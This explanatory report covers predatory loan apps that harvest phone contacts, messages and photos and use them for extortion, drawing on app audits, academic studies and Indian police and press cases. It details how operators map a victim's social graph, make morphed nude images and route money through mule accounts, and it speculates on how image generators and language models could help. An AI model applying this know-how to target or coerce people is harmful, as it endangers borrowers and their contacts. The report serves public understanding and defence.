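# Consumer apps, harvested phone data and AI-enabled blackmail

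## What is app-based blackmail, and why did it grow out of small loans?

App-based blackmail is extortion that uses data copied from the victim's own phone. An app's operator collects the victim's contacts, and often photos and messages, then threatens to shame the victim in front of family, friends and colleagues unless the victim pays. The best-known examples involve loan apps, which offer small, short-term loans from lenders that may or may not be licensed. Loan apps spread from the early 2010s in countries such as China, India, Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines, where many people own a phone but have no credit record that a bank would accept.

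Former recovery agents, who pressed borrowers to repay from call centres in Mexico, described their work to the Thomson Reuters Foundation, whose report Scroll.in republished. Supervisors told one of them to go through clients' contact lists, text messages and pictures as soon as a repayment was late. Agents also had to use their own phones to edit clients' photographs, add captions such as "Wanted for pedophilia", and threaten to send the results to people close to the client. "We specifically targeted contact names like Mom, Dad or Baby," said Enrique Hernández, who had worked in three such centres since September 2021. In South Asia, a doctored photo of this sort is usually called a morphed image, and it often shows the victim's face on a naked body.

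### From permission to threat

The scheme runs in four steps:

1. The app obtains permissions. A permission is the phone system's consent that lets an app read one kind of data, such as contacts or photos.
2. Data leaves the phone. Harvesting means copying personal data to the operator's servers beyond what the service needs.
3. The operator makes a threat: pay, or the people in your phone will hear about you.
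4. The victim pays, or the operator tells the contacts.

Phone owners can control their data only when the app asks for permission to access it. Deleting the app or switching off its access later does not remove the copy on the operator's server.

That phone usually runs Android. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) puts Android's market share at over 84% in Africa and 83% in Asia. Its tests of 434 loan apps found prohibited permission requests even among officially approved ones. Android sorts permissions by risk. According to Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, it grants low-risk "install-time" permissions automatically when the user installs an app. Access to contacts, location, camera and microphone needs a "runtime" permission, also called "dangerous", which the app has to request while it is running. A box then lets the user allow or deny the request.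 Closely related permissions share a box, so one tap may cover both sending and receiving text messages. According to the Android Open Source Project, users of Android 5.1 and earlier agreed to dangerous permissions at installation, and separate requests began with Android 6.0.

For a long time, users who allowed an app to see their contacts gave it their whole address book. Walker (2026), a Google product manager, concedes in the announcement *Contact Picker* that this permission often gave apps more data than they needed. Android 17 adds a picker that lets users choose which contacts to share and gives the app temporary access to only the fields it requested. The picker helps where a developer adopts it or an app store requires it, but a developer who wants to harvest contacts will prefer the whole list.

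iPhones offer a similar choice. Under Apple's *Accessing the contact store*, the owner can refuse, share selected contacts or share everything. The app must give a written reason, which the phone displays with the request. An app that already had full access before iOS 18 keeps it, though owners can turn access off for any individual app in the settings, as Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes.

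A borrower who needs the loan may be unable to refuse an app access to their phone data. The Logical Indian described a registration process in which refusing access cancels the loan. The security company Lookout (2022) found that most of the predatory loan apps it examined demanded permissions before the user could submit an application. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 29 low- and middle-income users of instant loan apps in India. Many treated the request for data as a test of honesty and felt that refusing would mean admitting doubt about repaying. One borrower compared sharing her data to pledging papers for a home loan or gold for a gold loan. With these apps, she said, "digitally we have to pledge all our information."

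### What a contact list gives away

The older Android contacts permission gave an app every name, email address and number in the phone's contacts. Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts* (2026) points out that an app can use these to map the owner's social network. The owner's social graph is this network as shown by contacts, call history and messages. Social-graph harassment is pressuring someone by threatening or shaming them in front of the people in that network.

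The average borrower in *Angry Borrowers* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had 248 contacts in his phone. That was too many to call, so the lender, a large Chinese company, picked out the family members, friends and colleagues the borrower spoke with and texted most. Labels such as "Mom" make the sorting easier. Ramesh and colleagues report that some Indian lenders also automated it by searching contact lists for words that suggest a close tie, and sometimes picked the wrong people.

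Collectors harass third-party contacts, people who never used the loan app or agreed to anything but whose numbers were in another person's phone. Privacy International (2021) describes a woman in the Philippines, Rachel, who received a call about a loan that an acquaintance named Tina had taken out. Rachel was angry that Tina had given away her number. One of Rachel's patients suggested, more plausibly, that Tina had let a loan app read her phone's directory and the company had found Rachel there.

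### Why small lenders want the list

A bank can check a credit record before it lends, and it can seize collateral or go to court if the borrower doesn't repay. Loan apps often can't do either. In China the central bank's credit system covered 910 million people in 2017, but only 430 million of them had a credit history, according to World Bank figures that Liao and colleagues cite. The loans in their sample of late payers were unsecured and averaged about $250, too little to justify a lawsuit. The lender also couldn't report defaulters to the public registry at the time. Of the loans that reached the collection stage, 43% ended in default.

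Phone data can stand in for part of the missing record. An early example is Tala, a Los Angeles company that began lending in Kenya in 2014 and scored applicants on their texts, calls and app use. In TED's *How can you trust if someone will repay a loan?* (2018), a profile of the founder, one good sign is regular contact with 58 or more people. Another is saving contacts under both first and last names, which supposedly makes a person 16 times more likely to repay. (That is hard to square with the overall repayment rate of over 90% in the same article.)

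*Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence, from about 417,000 applications to one large Indian lender. It uses a standard measure of how well a model ranks future defaulters above people who repay, where 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. The ordinary credit score reached 59%. Data on apps, contacts and calls reached 60.4% without the credit score, and adding detailed patterns from the call log raised the figure to 66%. These gains are modest, but they matter to people who have no credit score. By the paper's estimate, the lender could have approved 42% of the applicants it turned away while accepting only those with a predicted default risk under 10%, compared with an actual default rate of 12%.

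Lenders therefore have a legitimate reason to look at a borrower's phone, but a limited one. The useful signals in that study were the number of contacts, the number of calls, and how concentrated the calls were on a few people. A lender could compute these without storing any names, and needs names and phone numbers only if it intends to call someone.

One reason to call a borrower's contacts is to trace a borrower who has stopped responding. Late payers in the Indian data seemed less likely to answer calls from others, and a cousin or colleague may pick up when the borrower doesn't. For this purpose, too, a few references named by the borrower would be enough, which is what banks in Vietnam ask for.

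The other reason is that reputation can serve as security for the loan. *Social Collateral* (Diep-Nguyen and Dang, 2020) tested this with credit card customers of a large Vietnamese bank. Customers agreed that the bank could tell one of their references if they fell behind, and a random draw then decided which customers this would apply to. Delinquency was 2.2 percentage points, or 19%, lower in the group at risk of disclosure. The paper estimates that borrowers would pay about 9% of a month's income to keep a clean image among people they know, close to the 11% they would pay for a clean credit record.

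The effect was strong when the reference was a friend or co-worker and insignificant when it was a relative, which is odd given the Mexican agents' interest in borrowers' parents. But a bank's notice about a late payment is much milder than a photograph captioned "Wanted for pedophilia", and the experiment doesn't show how families would react to such a photograph.

It is less clear whether carrying out the threat helps a lender recover its money. Liao and colleagues studied a Chinese lender that began calling borrowers' contacts in October 2015, and they believe it was the first to do so. Its agents had more names than they could call in a day, so the study compared the last borrowers whose contacts they reached with similar borrowers they never got to. Borrowers whose contacts received a call defaulted more often, by 5.9 to 14.3 percentage points. Liao and colleagues think these borrowers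 felt betrayed and refused to pay out of anger. Another possible explanation is that borrowers have less to protect once the lender has exposed them. The researchers argue against this, partly because the effect faded after the summer of 2016, when press reports of student suicides had taught borrowers what to expect.

By contrast, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment with an online lending platform and found that notifying a late borrower's contacts significantly improved repayment. I'd give the randomised result more weight on cause and effect, but the two lenders may simply have handled the matter differently. Across the studies, the prospect of exposure influences people's behaviour. In *The Power of Non Monetary Incentive*, Brusa, Luo and Fang studied borrowers on an online lending platform in China. They found that those who responded to early incentives largely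 repaid on time, and that the social incentive worked through "the power of a credible announcement", which a blackmailer also needs.

Loan apps also attract people who are especially vulnerable to this pressure. Many of the Indian users whom Ramesh and colleagues interviewed had chosen an app to keep their borrowing secret, because a loan from a local moneylender starts gossip and asking relatives for money damages self-respect.

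### Debts, settled debts and invented debts

Press reports tend to use "loan-app harassment" for three different things. One is the abusive collection of a real, overdue debt. Newslaundry (2022) describes a case in Pune, India, where relatives of a man named Sohail Shaikh received morphed photos of his wife after he failed to repay a loan he had taken through two apps.

Operators can also keep demanding money after the borrower has repaid, because they still hold the borrower's contacts and photos. Finally, some operators extort people who installed an app, or perhaps only started an application, but never took a loan, by inventing a debt.

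A single report often doesn't show which of these took place. Newslaundry also reports that Sandeep Koregaonkar, 38, died by suicide after morphed photos of him went to colleagues, friends and relatives "after he downloaded a loan app", which would fit all three. Timing makes it even harder to tell, because operators sometimes waited for the repayment deadline to pass before starting the harassment and sometimes did not, according to Help Net Security's *Predatory loan mobile apps grab data, harass users and their contacts*.

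The distinction matters financially as well as legally. A lender who abuses real borrowers has to put up capital, risks default, and can claim only so much, even with inflated fees. Once the debt is settled, or if it never existed, the blackmailer has no such limit on demands and relies entirely on the harvested data. Some apps fall between the two, using loans as bait. CyberGuy's *Dangerous malware targets you through fake loan app* describes SpyLend, which appeared on Google's app store as a money-management tool called "Finance Simplified". It offered fast loans with few documents and took users' contacts, messages, call logs, photos and location. Its downloads rose from 50,000 to 100,000 in a week, while user reviews were already complaining of blackmail.

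### Where AI could enter

An image generator is an AI system that produces pictures from a written description or alters an existing photo. A nudify tool is a narrower service that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. Blackmailers could use either one at the threat stage to make the morphed image that a recovery agent used to make by hand. The victim's contacts would then see that image if the victim refused to pay.

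A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, and recent versions also interpret images and speech. Blackmailers could use one at almost any stage. It can write the code of the app that asks for permissions, then sort the harvested contacts and messages to find the victim's mother, employer or an embarrassing secret. It can also write the threat in the victim's own language, answer the reply, and message the contacts.

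People were already doing most of this with ordinary photo editors, word searches and call scripts, so the main question is whether AI adds a new danger or lowers the cost of existing methods. Lower costs alone could be bad enough. The Chinese lender's roughly 200 collection agents reached the contacts behind only 75% of its delinquent loans, a shortfall that Liao and colleagues attribute to workload. Reading private messages is the better candidate for a new danger. A phone may hold years of them, and no call-centre agent had time to search them all for the one thing its owner would pay to hide.

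## What data do loan apps take from a phone?

Openly predatory loan apps copy nearly everything that Android lets them read, including contacts, call logs, text messages, calendar entries, location and a list of the other apps on the phone. It is less clear what licensed apps take. Many declare permissions that the rules forbid, but researchers have found only a handful of apps on official registers sending contacts or messages to a server.

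### An audit in five countries

The widest test of licensed loan apps is by Akanji and colleagues, computer scientists at Boston University. In July 2025 they searched the public registers of digital lenders in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. They found 342 approved apps and about 92 delisted ones, which regulators had struck off or, in Nigeria, put on a watchlist. (They give the total as 434 in some places and 435 in others.) They downloaded the approved apps from Google's store and the delisted ones from archives of old Android software. Of the approved apps, 191 were from Nigeria, so the overall percentages are heavily weighted towards that country.

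The researchers first had to turn legal text into rules a computer could check. This was easy for Google's policy, which names eight Android permissions that loan apps may not request. They cover contacts, phone numbers, photos, videos, reading and writing shared storage, precise location, and the list of installed apps. National regulators write in ordinary language, so the researchers had to work out which permissions their rules covered. For example, they treated a ban on reading the "contact list" as a ban on three permissions, which let an app read contacts, edit them, and see which accounts the owner has set up on the phone.

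Two Android experts did this translation by hand, which took several hours per country. The team then gave the regulations to three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Grok 3 missed several entries. The other two covered every type of data the experts had found, in under two minutes per regulation. The researchers therefore combined those two models' answers and had experts check the result.

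The researchers counted only unconditional bans. Indonesia allows any access if the user consents, and nobody can tell from an app's code whether a user really consented, so no Indonesian app could fail the national test. They also drew up a merged list of everything Google bans plus other high-risk permissions that at least one country bans.

The researchers next inspected the apps without running them. Every Android app has a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it may use. The researchers marked an app as a violator if its manifest listed even one banned permission, whether or not the app ever used it. They then searched the code for commands that read the protected data, and used a tool called FlowDroid to trace whether that data could pass from those commands to others that send data over the internet.

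Finally, the researchers ran the apps that had such a route. They used a phone with Android's usual restrictions switched off, and a monitoring program logged what each app read and where it sent the data. They opened each app and responded to its permission requests, but stopped before registration because applying for a loan takes a government ID, a local phone number and a bank account, and they were unwilling to fabricate borrowers' identities.

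The inspection of the manifests gave these results for approved apps:

| Country | Approved apps | Broke national rules | Broke Google's rules | Broke the merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 52 | 0 | 26 | 27 |
| Kenya | 32 | 13 | 15 | 24 |
| Nigeria | 191 | 92 | 69 | 145 |
| Pakistan | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Philippines | 56 | 27 | 28 | 46 |
| Total | 342 | 141 | 147 | 251 |

Of the approved apps, 41% violated national rules, 43% violated Google's and 73% violated the merged list. After the researchers disclosed their findings, Google removed 93 of the apps from its store and continued investigating the rest. The paper's abstract gives more than 300 million installs for the removed apps, but its introduction gives the same figure for all the violators.

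### What a violation means

Of the 251 approved apps that fail the merged list, the country-by-country counts imply that 178 broke Google's rules or those of their own country. (Akanji and colleagues give this number as 147 when describing their disclosure to Google, but that is the count for Google's rules alone.) The other 73 complied with every outright ban that applied to them. For example, an app in the Philippines that reads call logs fails the merged list because Kenya and Nigeria ban that access, although neither Google's loan policy nor the Philippines does. The merged list is a proposal for what the rules should be. It may well be a good one, but it did not legally bind those 73 lenders.

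Violations of existing rules also differ in how useful they would be to a blackmailer. Thirty-seven approved apps broke Google's rules but not their country's, and 26 of those were Indonesian. The usual violation was access to precise location, which 21 apps declared, or to shared storage, which 14 could write to and 12 could read. Only four declared access to contacts. Storage access may simply let borrowers upload an identity card, although a lender can allow that without seeing the rest of the phone.

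Contacts are the heart of social-graph harassment, and on these the national results say more than Google's. The outright bans in Kenya and the Philippines cover only contacts, accounts and, in Kenya, call logs. Every app that broke them had therefore declared access to at least one of these. That makes 40 of the 88 approved apps in the two countries, which is a lot. (The bans in Nigeria and Pakistan also cover photos and files, so their totals don't separate the two kinds of access.)

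The researchers may have interpreted Kenya's rule too broadly, though. They treated it as a ban on the permissions themselves, but their table describes it as a ban on using contacts for debt collection. A Kenyan lender that reads contacts for another purpose might be within the law.

A declared permission shows that an app can ask for data such as contacts or photos, but not that the user allowed access or that the lender misused the data.

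Banned permissions are a weak guide to abuse, since the apps that regulators delisted look only a little worse than the approved ones. About 51% of the delisted apps broke national rules, against 42% of the approved ones. On the merged list, the approved apps did slightly worse, at 74% against 72%. In Pakistan, nine of the 11 approved apps broke the rules, as did nine of the 28 delisted ones. Regulators may mostly delist lenders for other reasons, such as missing paperwork. Or approved lenders may often have the same technical means as banned ones and differ in how they treat people who pay late. Counting permissions can't show which explanation is right.

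### Call logs can replace a contact list

Thirty-one approved apps broke national rules but not Google's. Twenty-five of them declared access to the call log, which Google's list of banned permissions for loan apps doesn't include. Akanji and colleagues argue that this is a loophole, because an app that can't read the address book can rebuild much of it from the call log.

Malicious loan apps copy the phone's call log, according to *SpyLoan*, Ruiz's 2024 report for the security company McAfee. For each call, they take the number, date and duration, whether it was incoming, outgoing or missed, and the contact's name if the phone has it. A name such as "Mom" can reveal which number belongs to a relative.

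For a recovery agent, the call log may be more useful than the address book. The address book lists plumbers, old classmates and people the owner has forgotten, while the log shows whom the owner talks to now and for how long. The Chinese lender in Liao and colleagues' study used this information to choose whom to call. The log mainly covers ordinary phone calls, so it will probably show less about a borrower who calls family over WhatsApp.

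A ban on collecting call logs would deprive honest lenders of useful information, because call patterns helped predict defaults in Agarwal and colleagues' Indian data. Akanji and colleagues nevertheless recommend that Google add call logs to its banned list, along with the other permissions that national regulators already prohibit.

### What the apps sent when they ran

Including delisted apps, 317 apps failed the merged list. All of them could connect to the internet and contained at least one command that reads sensitive data. FlowDroid found a complete route from reading the data to sending it in 166 of them. Location data had such a route in 59 apps, the most of any type, followed by the contents of storage in 46. Sixteen apps had a route for media files, 15 for device identifiers such as the SIM card's serial number, 14 for contacts, 12 for text messages and eight for the list of installed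 apps.

Of those 166 apps, 148 ran on the test phone. The other 18 crashed, typically because they had defences against test equipment. Many of the 148 requested high-risk permissions at startup and closed or blocked the user if the user refused. Once they had permission, 37 started sending data immediately, before the user had registered or applied for a loan.

Twenty-nine of the 37 apps sent location, and two sent a complete list of installed apps. Only the other six sent the sort of material a blackmailer would want: contacts, text messages and image metadata (details about the pictures, not the pictures themselves). These six also sent the list of installed apps, and they sent all of this data from the opening screen.

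Six of the 148 apps uploaded contacts or texts before the user had typed a name. That is a small share, and much less alarming than 251 of 342, but it looks like a lot given that only 14 apps had a traceable route for contacts and only 12 had one for texts. The researchers pooled approved and delisted apps in this test, so the six may not all have been licensed.

The tests probably missed a lot of collection too, because they could not reach the loan application, and a lender has little need for a contact list until someone applies. The researchers ran all 26 Indonesian apps that had broken Google's rules, and none accessed contacts, call logs, messages or storage at launch. They think any such access happens during the application. Android also loads much of an app's code only when the user reaches the screen that needs it, so some of the code they wanted to monitor may not have been in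 memory.

FlowDroid sometimes reports routes that no real use of the app would follow, and it can miss routes in code that developers have deliberately scrambled. Akanji and colleagues expected little scrambling because they were studying legitimate lenders. That is fair for most of the register, but an audit especially needs to find apps that hide their data collection.

The study did not cover unlicensed apps. It also did not cover India or Thailand, which had no public register of loan apps when the researchers collected their data. India is a big omission. Ruiz ranks it first among the countries where McAfee detected fake loan apps in the third quarter of 2024, although this ranking partly reflects where McAfee has customers.

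A repeat of the audit could now include India, where Google has required new personal loan apps to be on a public list kept by the central bank since October 2025. Existing apps had until the end of January 2026. According to Outlook Business, India's cybercrime agency I4C ordered Google in August 2026 to remove six loan apps, accusing the operators of harvesting identity and financial details and of accessing contacts, photo galleries and cameras. Outlook Business also reported that I4C made the same accusation about three more apps in a second notice that month. Google removed all nine.

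### Apps built to extort

Security companies study the other end of the market, where the loan is mostly a pretext. One of them, ESET, calls loan apps that spy on their users "SpyLoan" apps. In 2023 its researchers reported 18 of them to Google. Together, the apps had been downloaded more than 12 million times from Google's store. Google removed 17, and the developers of the other changed its permissions and functions enough that ESET no longer classed it as SpyLoan.

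To apply for a loan through a SpyLoan app, the user accepts the terms, grants the permissions and confirms a phone number with a code sent by text. A form then asks for an address, proof of income, bank details, photos of both sides of an identity card and a selfie. Meanwhile the app sends encrypted data to the operators' server. ESET lists the data usually taken as the accounts on the phone, call logs, calendar events, installed apps, Wi-Fi details and information about files, and adds that contacts, location and text messages are also at risk. The operators offered no way to apply through a website because, according to ESET, a browser can't reach the data they need for blackmail.

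The developers openly listed the permissions in their privacy policies and invented reasons for them. They said they needed call logs "to confirm our app is installed on your own phone", the calendar to schedule payment reminders, and media files for a risk assessment. As ESET points out, a borrower can upload a chosen picture without giving the app access to the whole gallery, and a lender can send payment reminders by email. Some policies gave reasons for collecting personal data and then stated that the app collected no sensitive data.

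Ruiz analysed 15 apps with over eight million installs and found that the developers had encrypted text in the code that would give away what the apps did. One string, once decrypted, was the internal address of the phone's text messages, which the app used to copy every text with its date, sender or recipient, and status. Encryption like this could defeat a tool like FlowDroid, but the key was also inside the app, so a determined analyst could still read everything.

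The same apps collected file names, sizes and dates from the download folder, the owner's email and social media accounts, the last known location converted into a street address, and readings from the phone's motion sensors. Much of this is no use for shaming anyone, but it can identify a device and help an operator recognise the same person under another name. The 15 apps shared a framework and used similar server addresses across South America, southern Asia and Africa. Ruiz takes this as a sign of a single developer or of a kit sold to criminals.

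RapiPlata, a newer app that offered quick loans to Colombians, was on Google Play from October 2024 to March 2025 and had over 100,000 downloads. According to Check Point's *Malicious Loan App Removed from iOS and Google Play App Store*, it uploaded the phone's texts, call logs and calendar the first time the user opened it.

The app's stated reason for reading texts was to assess creditworthiness, and it did search them for keywords. Some were relevant, such as the Spanish words for "balance", "loan" and "payment". Others were "para" (for), "por" (by) and "esta" (this), which would match almost any message in Spanish. Some versions skipped the search and sent every text. Check Point calls the filter an illusion of selectivity, and the word list supports that description.

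RapiPlata was also on Apple's App Store, but Check Point's own account places the data theft in the Android version, and Apple's system does not let ordinary apps read the text inbox or call log. This weakens Check Point's lengthy warning about what criminals could do with texts and call logs from iPhones. The app could still take iPhone users' contacts, photos and whatever they typed into the form.

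An app removed from the store may go on gathering information in the background on phones that already have it, according to Malwarebytes' *Predatory app downloaded 100,000 times from Google Play Store steals data*. RapiPlata's website also kept a fake Google Play button that downloaded the app from elsewhere.

The number of permissions is a poor guide to danger here too. CYFIRMA's *Pakistan-based Threat Actor Targets Indians with Fake Loan Android Application* (2024) describes an app called Moneyfine, whose operators relied mainly on contacts, call logs and the camera. Because it asked for so few permissions, many antivirus programs did not flag it. Users took a selfie as an identity check when they signed up, and the operators turned it into a nude image and threatened to send it to the users' contacts. An audit against Google's eight banned permissions would have caught the app's access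 to contacts but not the selfie, because the list leaves out the camera and the user took the picture willingly.

Security companies differ on whether loan apps steal photos. Malwarebytes lists photos among the stolen data, but ESET found apps that sent information about image files without the images, and Ruiz found apps that only counted the photos. Some operators may well copy whole galleries, but to make a morphed image they need only a picture of the borrower's face, which nearly every borrower supplies during registration.

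For the apps they cover, these analyses are stronger evidence than an audit of manifests, because the analysts followed the data to the server. They are weak evidence about the average loan app, since security companies sell protection and pick out the worst cases. Download counts also don't show how many people were harmed, and most of what the analyses report about the blackmail itself comes from user reviews. One Colombian reviewer of RapiPlata reported never finishing registration but receiving threatening emails within hours, demanding repayment of a loan that was never paid out. ESET found similar complaints about the apps it studied.

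### Why people tap "allow"

Munyendo, Acar and Aviv interviewed users of loan apps in Kenya for a 2022 study, "Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures". According to Akanji and colleagues, the study found that people often agreed to invasive permissions despite misgivings because they needed the money. They had weighed a vague future risk against an immediate need such as rent or school fees. The apps "give you money gently, and then they come for your neck," in a phrase from research on digital credit that *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) quotes in its history of Kenyan credit scoring.

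In *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, Pervez, Rahat and colleagues (2026) report from the same Kenyan interviews that the most common abuse of permissions was lenders contacting people in a borrower's phone, without consent, after a default. Several users said that lenders had threatened their relatives and friends. Interviews like these are good for learning people's reasons but can't show how common each reason is.

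Other people don't knowingly choose to give apps access to their data. Pervez and colleagues interviewed 34 factory workers in Lahore, Pakistan, who had trouble reading text-heavy phone screens. Twenty-eight could not recall an app ever asking for permission. Seven of the 34 insisted they had never seen a permission box, even after the researchers showed them a picture of one. Nineteen said they didn't know why apps request permissions. One man was sure that his photos could reach others only if he sent them himself.

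Eight of the workers relied on a relative or shopkeeper to install apps for them. Permission requests tend to appear during setup, so the helper taps "allow" and the phone's owner never sees them. "The girl who downloaded things for me told me my data is protected," one worker said. Two others trusted Google to have vetted the apps in its store.

Twenty of the 34 participants had never used a formal financial app, so the study is better evidence about phones in general than about loans. Still, one worker had heard that the apps "call your cousins and annoy you."

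Even experienced phone users can misunderstand app permissions. Pervez and colleagues cite an earlier survey of people who had used Android for an average of five years, a third of whom did not know that allowing access once allows it from then on. Privacy policies are not always reliable either. *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated Mobile Money Services* (2024) reports that Bowers and colleagues examined the policies of 51 digital lenders and found that they often left out data the apps collected. SpyLoan policies also give invented reasons for collecting data.

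Pervez and colleagues also tried a remedy, using Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarize each app's privacy policy in 250 simple words, then translating the summary into Urdu and playing it aloud. Two lawyers checked ten of the summaries and found no invented practices, though two needed small corrections. Before listening, 88% of the men and 73% of the women felt confident about installing a financial app. Afterwards, 86% of the men but only 42% of the women were cautious. When the researchers added AI-generated pictures of worst-case outcomes, such as a stranger tracking someone's home to illustrate location access, caution rose to 94% among men and 92% among women.

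The study used deliberately alarming pictures and asked for new ratings straight after showing them, so a rise in caution was almost certain. The workers also didn't have to turn down a loan to act on that caution, as many of the borrowers in Kenya and India would have had to.

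## How is the data used against borrowers and their contacts?

Making money from a harvested contact list takes a lot of phone calls. The best view of the people who make them comes from *The Trap: India's Deadliest Scam*, a documentary released in October 2023 by BBC Eye, the BBC's investigative unit. The journalist Poonam Agarwal spent 18 months on it. An insider secretly filmed for her in call centres in Delhi and nearby Noida, and her team posed as investors to get a manager and an owner to talk. According to Newslaundry's *Fraud, intimidation, suicide*, Agarwal also met two borrowers and the families of two others.

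### From the advertisement to the first threat

One advertisement in The Quint's *From Harassment to Suicides* offers a loan "in minimum time with minimum documentation", and one borrower interviewed by Ramesh and colleagues had the money within five minutes.

Bhumi Sinha, a lawyer in Mumbai, needed money because her salary was late. She borrowed from an app called Asan Loan and had seven days to repay. Agents began calling on the fifth day. She received over 50 calls a day with threats and abuse, and the callers said they would target her contacts next. She took out a second loan at a higher rate to repay the first, and then another. The operators then sent fake nude photos of her to everyone in her phone, including her daughter and friends of her father. Sinha thought of suicide. She eventually paid what she owed and survived with the support of her daughter, family and friends, according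 to Prabal's *Instant loan apps*.

India's financial-crime agency, the Enforcement Directorate (2024), investigated a group of apps that lent ₹5,000 to ₹10,000 for about seven to 15 days and kept 20–30% of the loan as a "processing fee". The Hindu's *Despite warnings, people still fall prey to loan app scams* describes Sudha (not her real name), who borrowed ₹60,000 from three apps and received about ₹48,000. The loans were due in a week, and the messages began on the morning of the sixth day. Sudha sent part payments through links the callers gave her, but the lenders never credited them, so her debt kept growing.

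A large fee isn't enough to identify a criminal lender. The platforms that Ramesh and colleagues' interviewees used often kept 20–25% too, but they typically gave borrowers between 15 days and six months to repay. The harm comes from the short term. Suppose an app approves ₹10,000, keeps a quarter and wants the full amount back in a week. The borrower gets ₹7,500. To repay the ₹10,000 with another loan on the same terms, the borrower must take out ₹13,333, and a week later ₹17,778. If this continues, the borrower owes about ₹31,600 by the end of the fifth week, before any interest or late fees, after receiving only ₹7,500 in cash.

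The agents want borrowers to borrow again. The Enforcement Directorate found that agents suggested repaying one app with a new loan from another. This may also be why the calls start early, since a borrower who panics on the fifth day of a seven-day loan still has time to find a second app.

### Who does what

The company that owns the app often hires another firm to make the calls. One such firm was Jiya Liang Infotech in Pune, where police from the Hyderabad area arrested three people in December 2020, according to NewsMeter's *Instant loan apps* (2020). Two of them were its founders, Parshuram Takve and his Chinese wife, Liang Tian Tian. The police commissioner said the firm employed 650 people and collected for three companies that ran 16 apps between them, according to Telangana Today's *3 more arrested by Rachakonda police in loan app fraud case*.

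The firm was six months old. Police told The Hans India's *Hyderabad* that Takve had closed an earlier outsourcing business during the Covid lockdown that March, and that in June the couple opened the new one and hired a personnel manager to recruit callers. The couple could not produce valid contracts with their clients, or any licence that allowed those clients to lend. Police also said the clients had in several instances paid out loans nobody had applied for, then demanded repayment with heavy interest.

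This arrangement lets an app owner keep launching apps under new names without building a call centre each time, and blame the contractor for the threats. It also lets the recovery firm keep its staff when it loses a client. A borrower who repaid one of the 16 apps with a loan from another may have owed the money to the same company throughout, and taken calls from the same call centre.

The Pune agents had instructions to call borrowers from their personal mobile numbers, according to Outlook India's *Chinese Woman Among 3 Held For Loan Apps Fraud In Telangana*. This saves the firm money, and a borrower can't easily block hundreds of unrelated numbers. It also means that a borrower who complains to the police will give them a junior employee's number from the call log.

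Some app owners run their own call centres. In another case from the same month, Hyderabad-area police described a man who had set up two companies in 2019 with help from a firm in Singapore, put his loan apps on Google's store and opened four call centres, each under its own company name. One associate scouted locations, others managed individual centres, and another handled the bank accounts. Police said these apps kept 25–30% of each loan, according to Telangana Today's *Instant loan fraud*.

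These groups need to be as careful with bank accounts as with calls, because repayments, unlike most threats, leave a trail. The group in the Enforcement Directorate's 2024 case made two employees sign papers as directors, then opened cryptocurrency accounts in their names. Over five months in 2020, ₹3.54 crore (₹35.4 million) came in through these accounts to fund loans. The group later turned ₹5.02 crore (₹50.2 million) of borrowers' repayments into cryptocurrency and moved it out of India, using wallets that someone had logged into from Hong Kong.

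Other lenders collected payments openly, through merchant accounts at payment companies such as Razorpay and Paytm, as in the case reported in Outlook Business' *Chinese Loan Apps*. Some used mule accounts, which are bank accounts whose holders let someone else move money through them. In January 2025 the Enforcement Directorate (2025) arrested four men whom it accused of taking ₹230.92 crore from over 400 mule accounts and sending it to Singapore, disguised as payments for software and services.

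Three weeks later the agency arrested two more men in the same case. It said they had arranged about 500 mule accounts, which took in ₹719 crore, and 26 cryptocurrency accounts. According to FinTech BizNews' *Rs7 Bn Credited To 500 Mule A/Cs; Chinese Loan App Scam* (2025), they earned ₹2 crore and ₹70 lakh, together under 0.4% of the money. The ₹719 crore may overstate what victims paid, since a rupee that passes through three mule accounts would count three times, but the men's share would still be very small.

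### What the hidden camera recorded

Agarwal told Newslaundry that about 70% of call-centre workers were women, which surprised her. One agent is filmed suggesting that a borrower sell a sister, a house or land to raise the money. The manager of the Noida centre says he would go to any lengths to collect. The insider said he now felt "guilty, but there was a lot of money involved".

According to Prabal, a manager told someone he took for an investor that agents learn to look for an applicant's weak points, and that any borrower's phone will hold the number of somebody "who can utterly destroy" them. The manager had a reason to boast, so his words alone would be weak evidence, but the filmed calls show the abuse itself. The search for one damaging contact also fits what the Mexican agents said about looking for "Mom" and "Baby" and what Ramesh and colleagues heard about lenders who scan contact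 lists for close relations.

In Sinha's case, though, the operators messaged everyone. Finding the one person whose opinion matters most makes a threat frightening, but messaging the whole contact list carries the threat out and leaves the borrower with less to protect. An operator might still do it to scare other borrowers, or because a mass message costs almost nothing and a few relatives may pay to make it stop.

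Operators in the Enforcement Directorate's 2024 case created WhatsApp groups of a borrower's contacts and posted the borrower's photo there with insults. A group is worse than private messages because each member can see who else has seen the photo, so nobody can discreetly ignore it, and the borrower can't explain things to one person at a time. The operators also made morphed images and threatened to post them on social media. AI tools have since been used in this kind of work. *Dozens held for using AI to coerce debtors* (Shahzad, 2026) reports on a raid on an illegal call centre in Pakistan.

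Agarwal thought the trade was changing by late 2023. She said operators had once used morphed images mainly against people in cities, but after news of the suicides spread (the film counts at least 60), they called only through WhatsApp and targeted people in rural areas. This is one reporter's impression, though a well-informed one. Complaints from 2026 show that operators were still using morphed images.

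### The trail to the owners, and the denials

Asan Loan, which had lent to Sinha, gave no address or office phone number. The BBC team followed leads to Takve, the founder of the Pune recovery firm, who had faced extortion charges in April 2022 and was by then on the run. According to The Federal's *The Trap*, his wife was a director of a recovery company called Jialiang Infotech, apparently the Pune firm under another spelling. The BBC team found two more companies behind it, Epoch Go Credit and Ajaya Solutions, and a money trail to Li Xiang, a businessman in Hong Kong.

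In 2020, police had also named Ajaya Solutions as one of the three clients, which gives the trail some independent support unless the BBC started from the police file.

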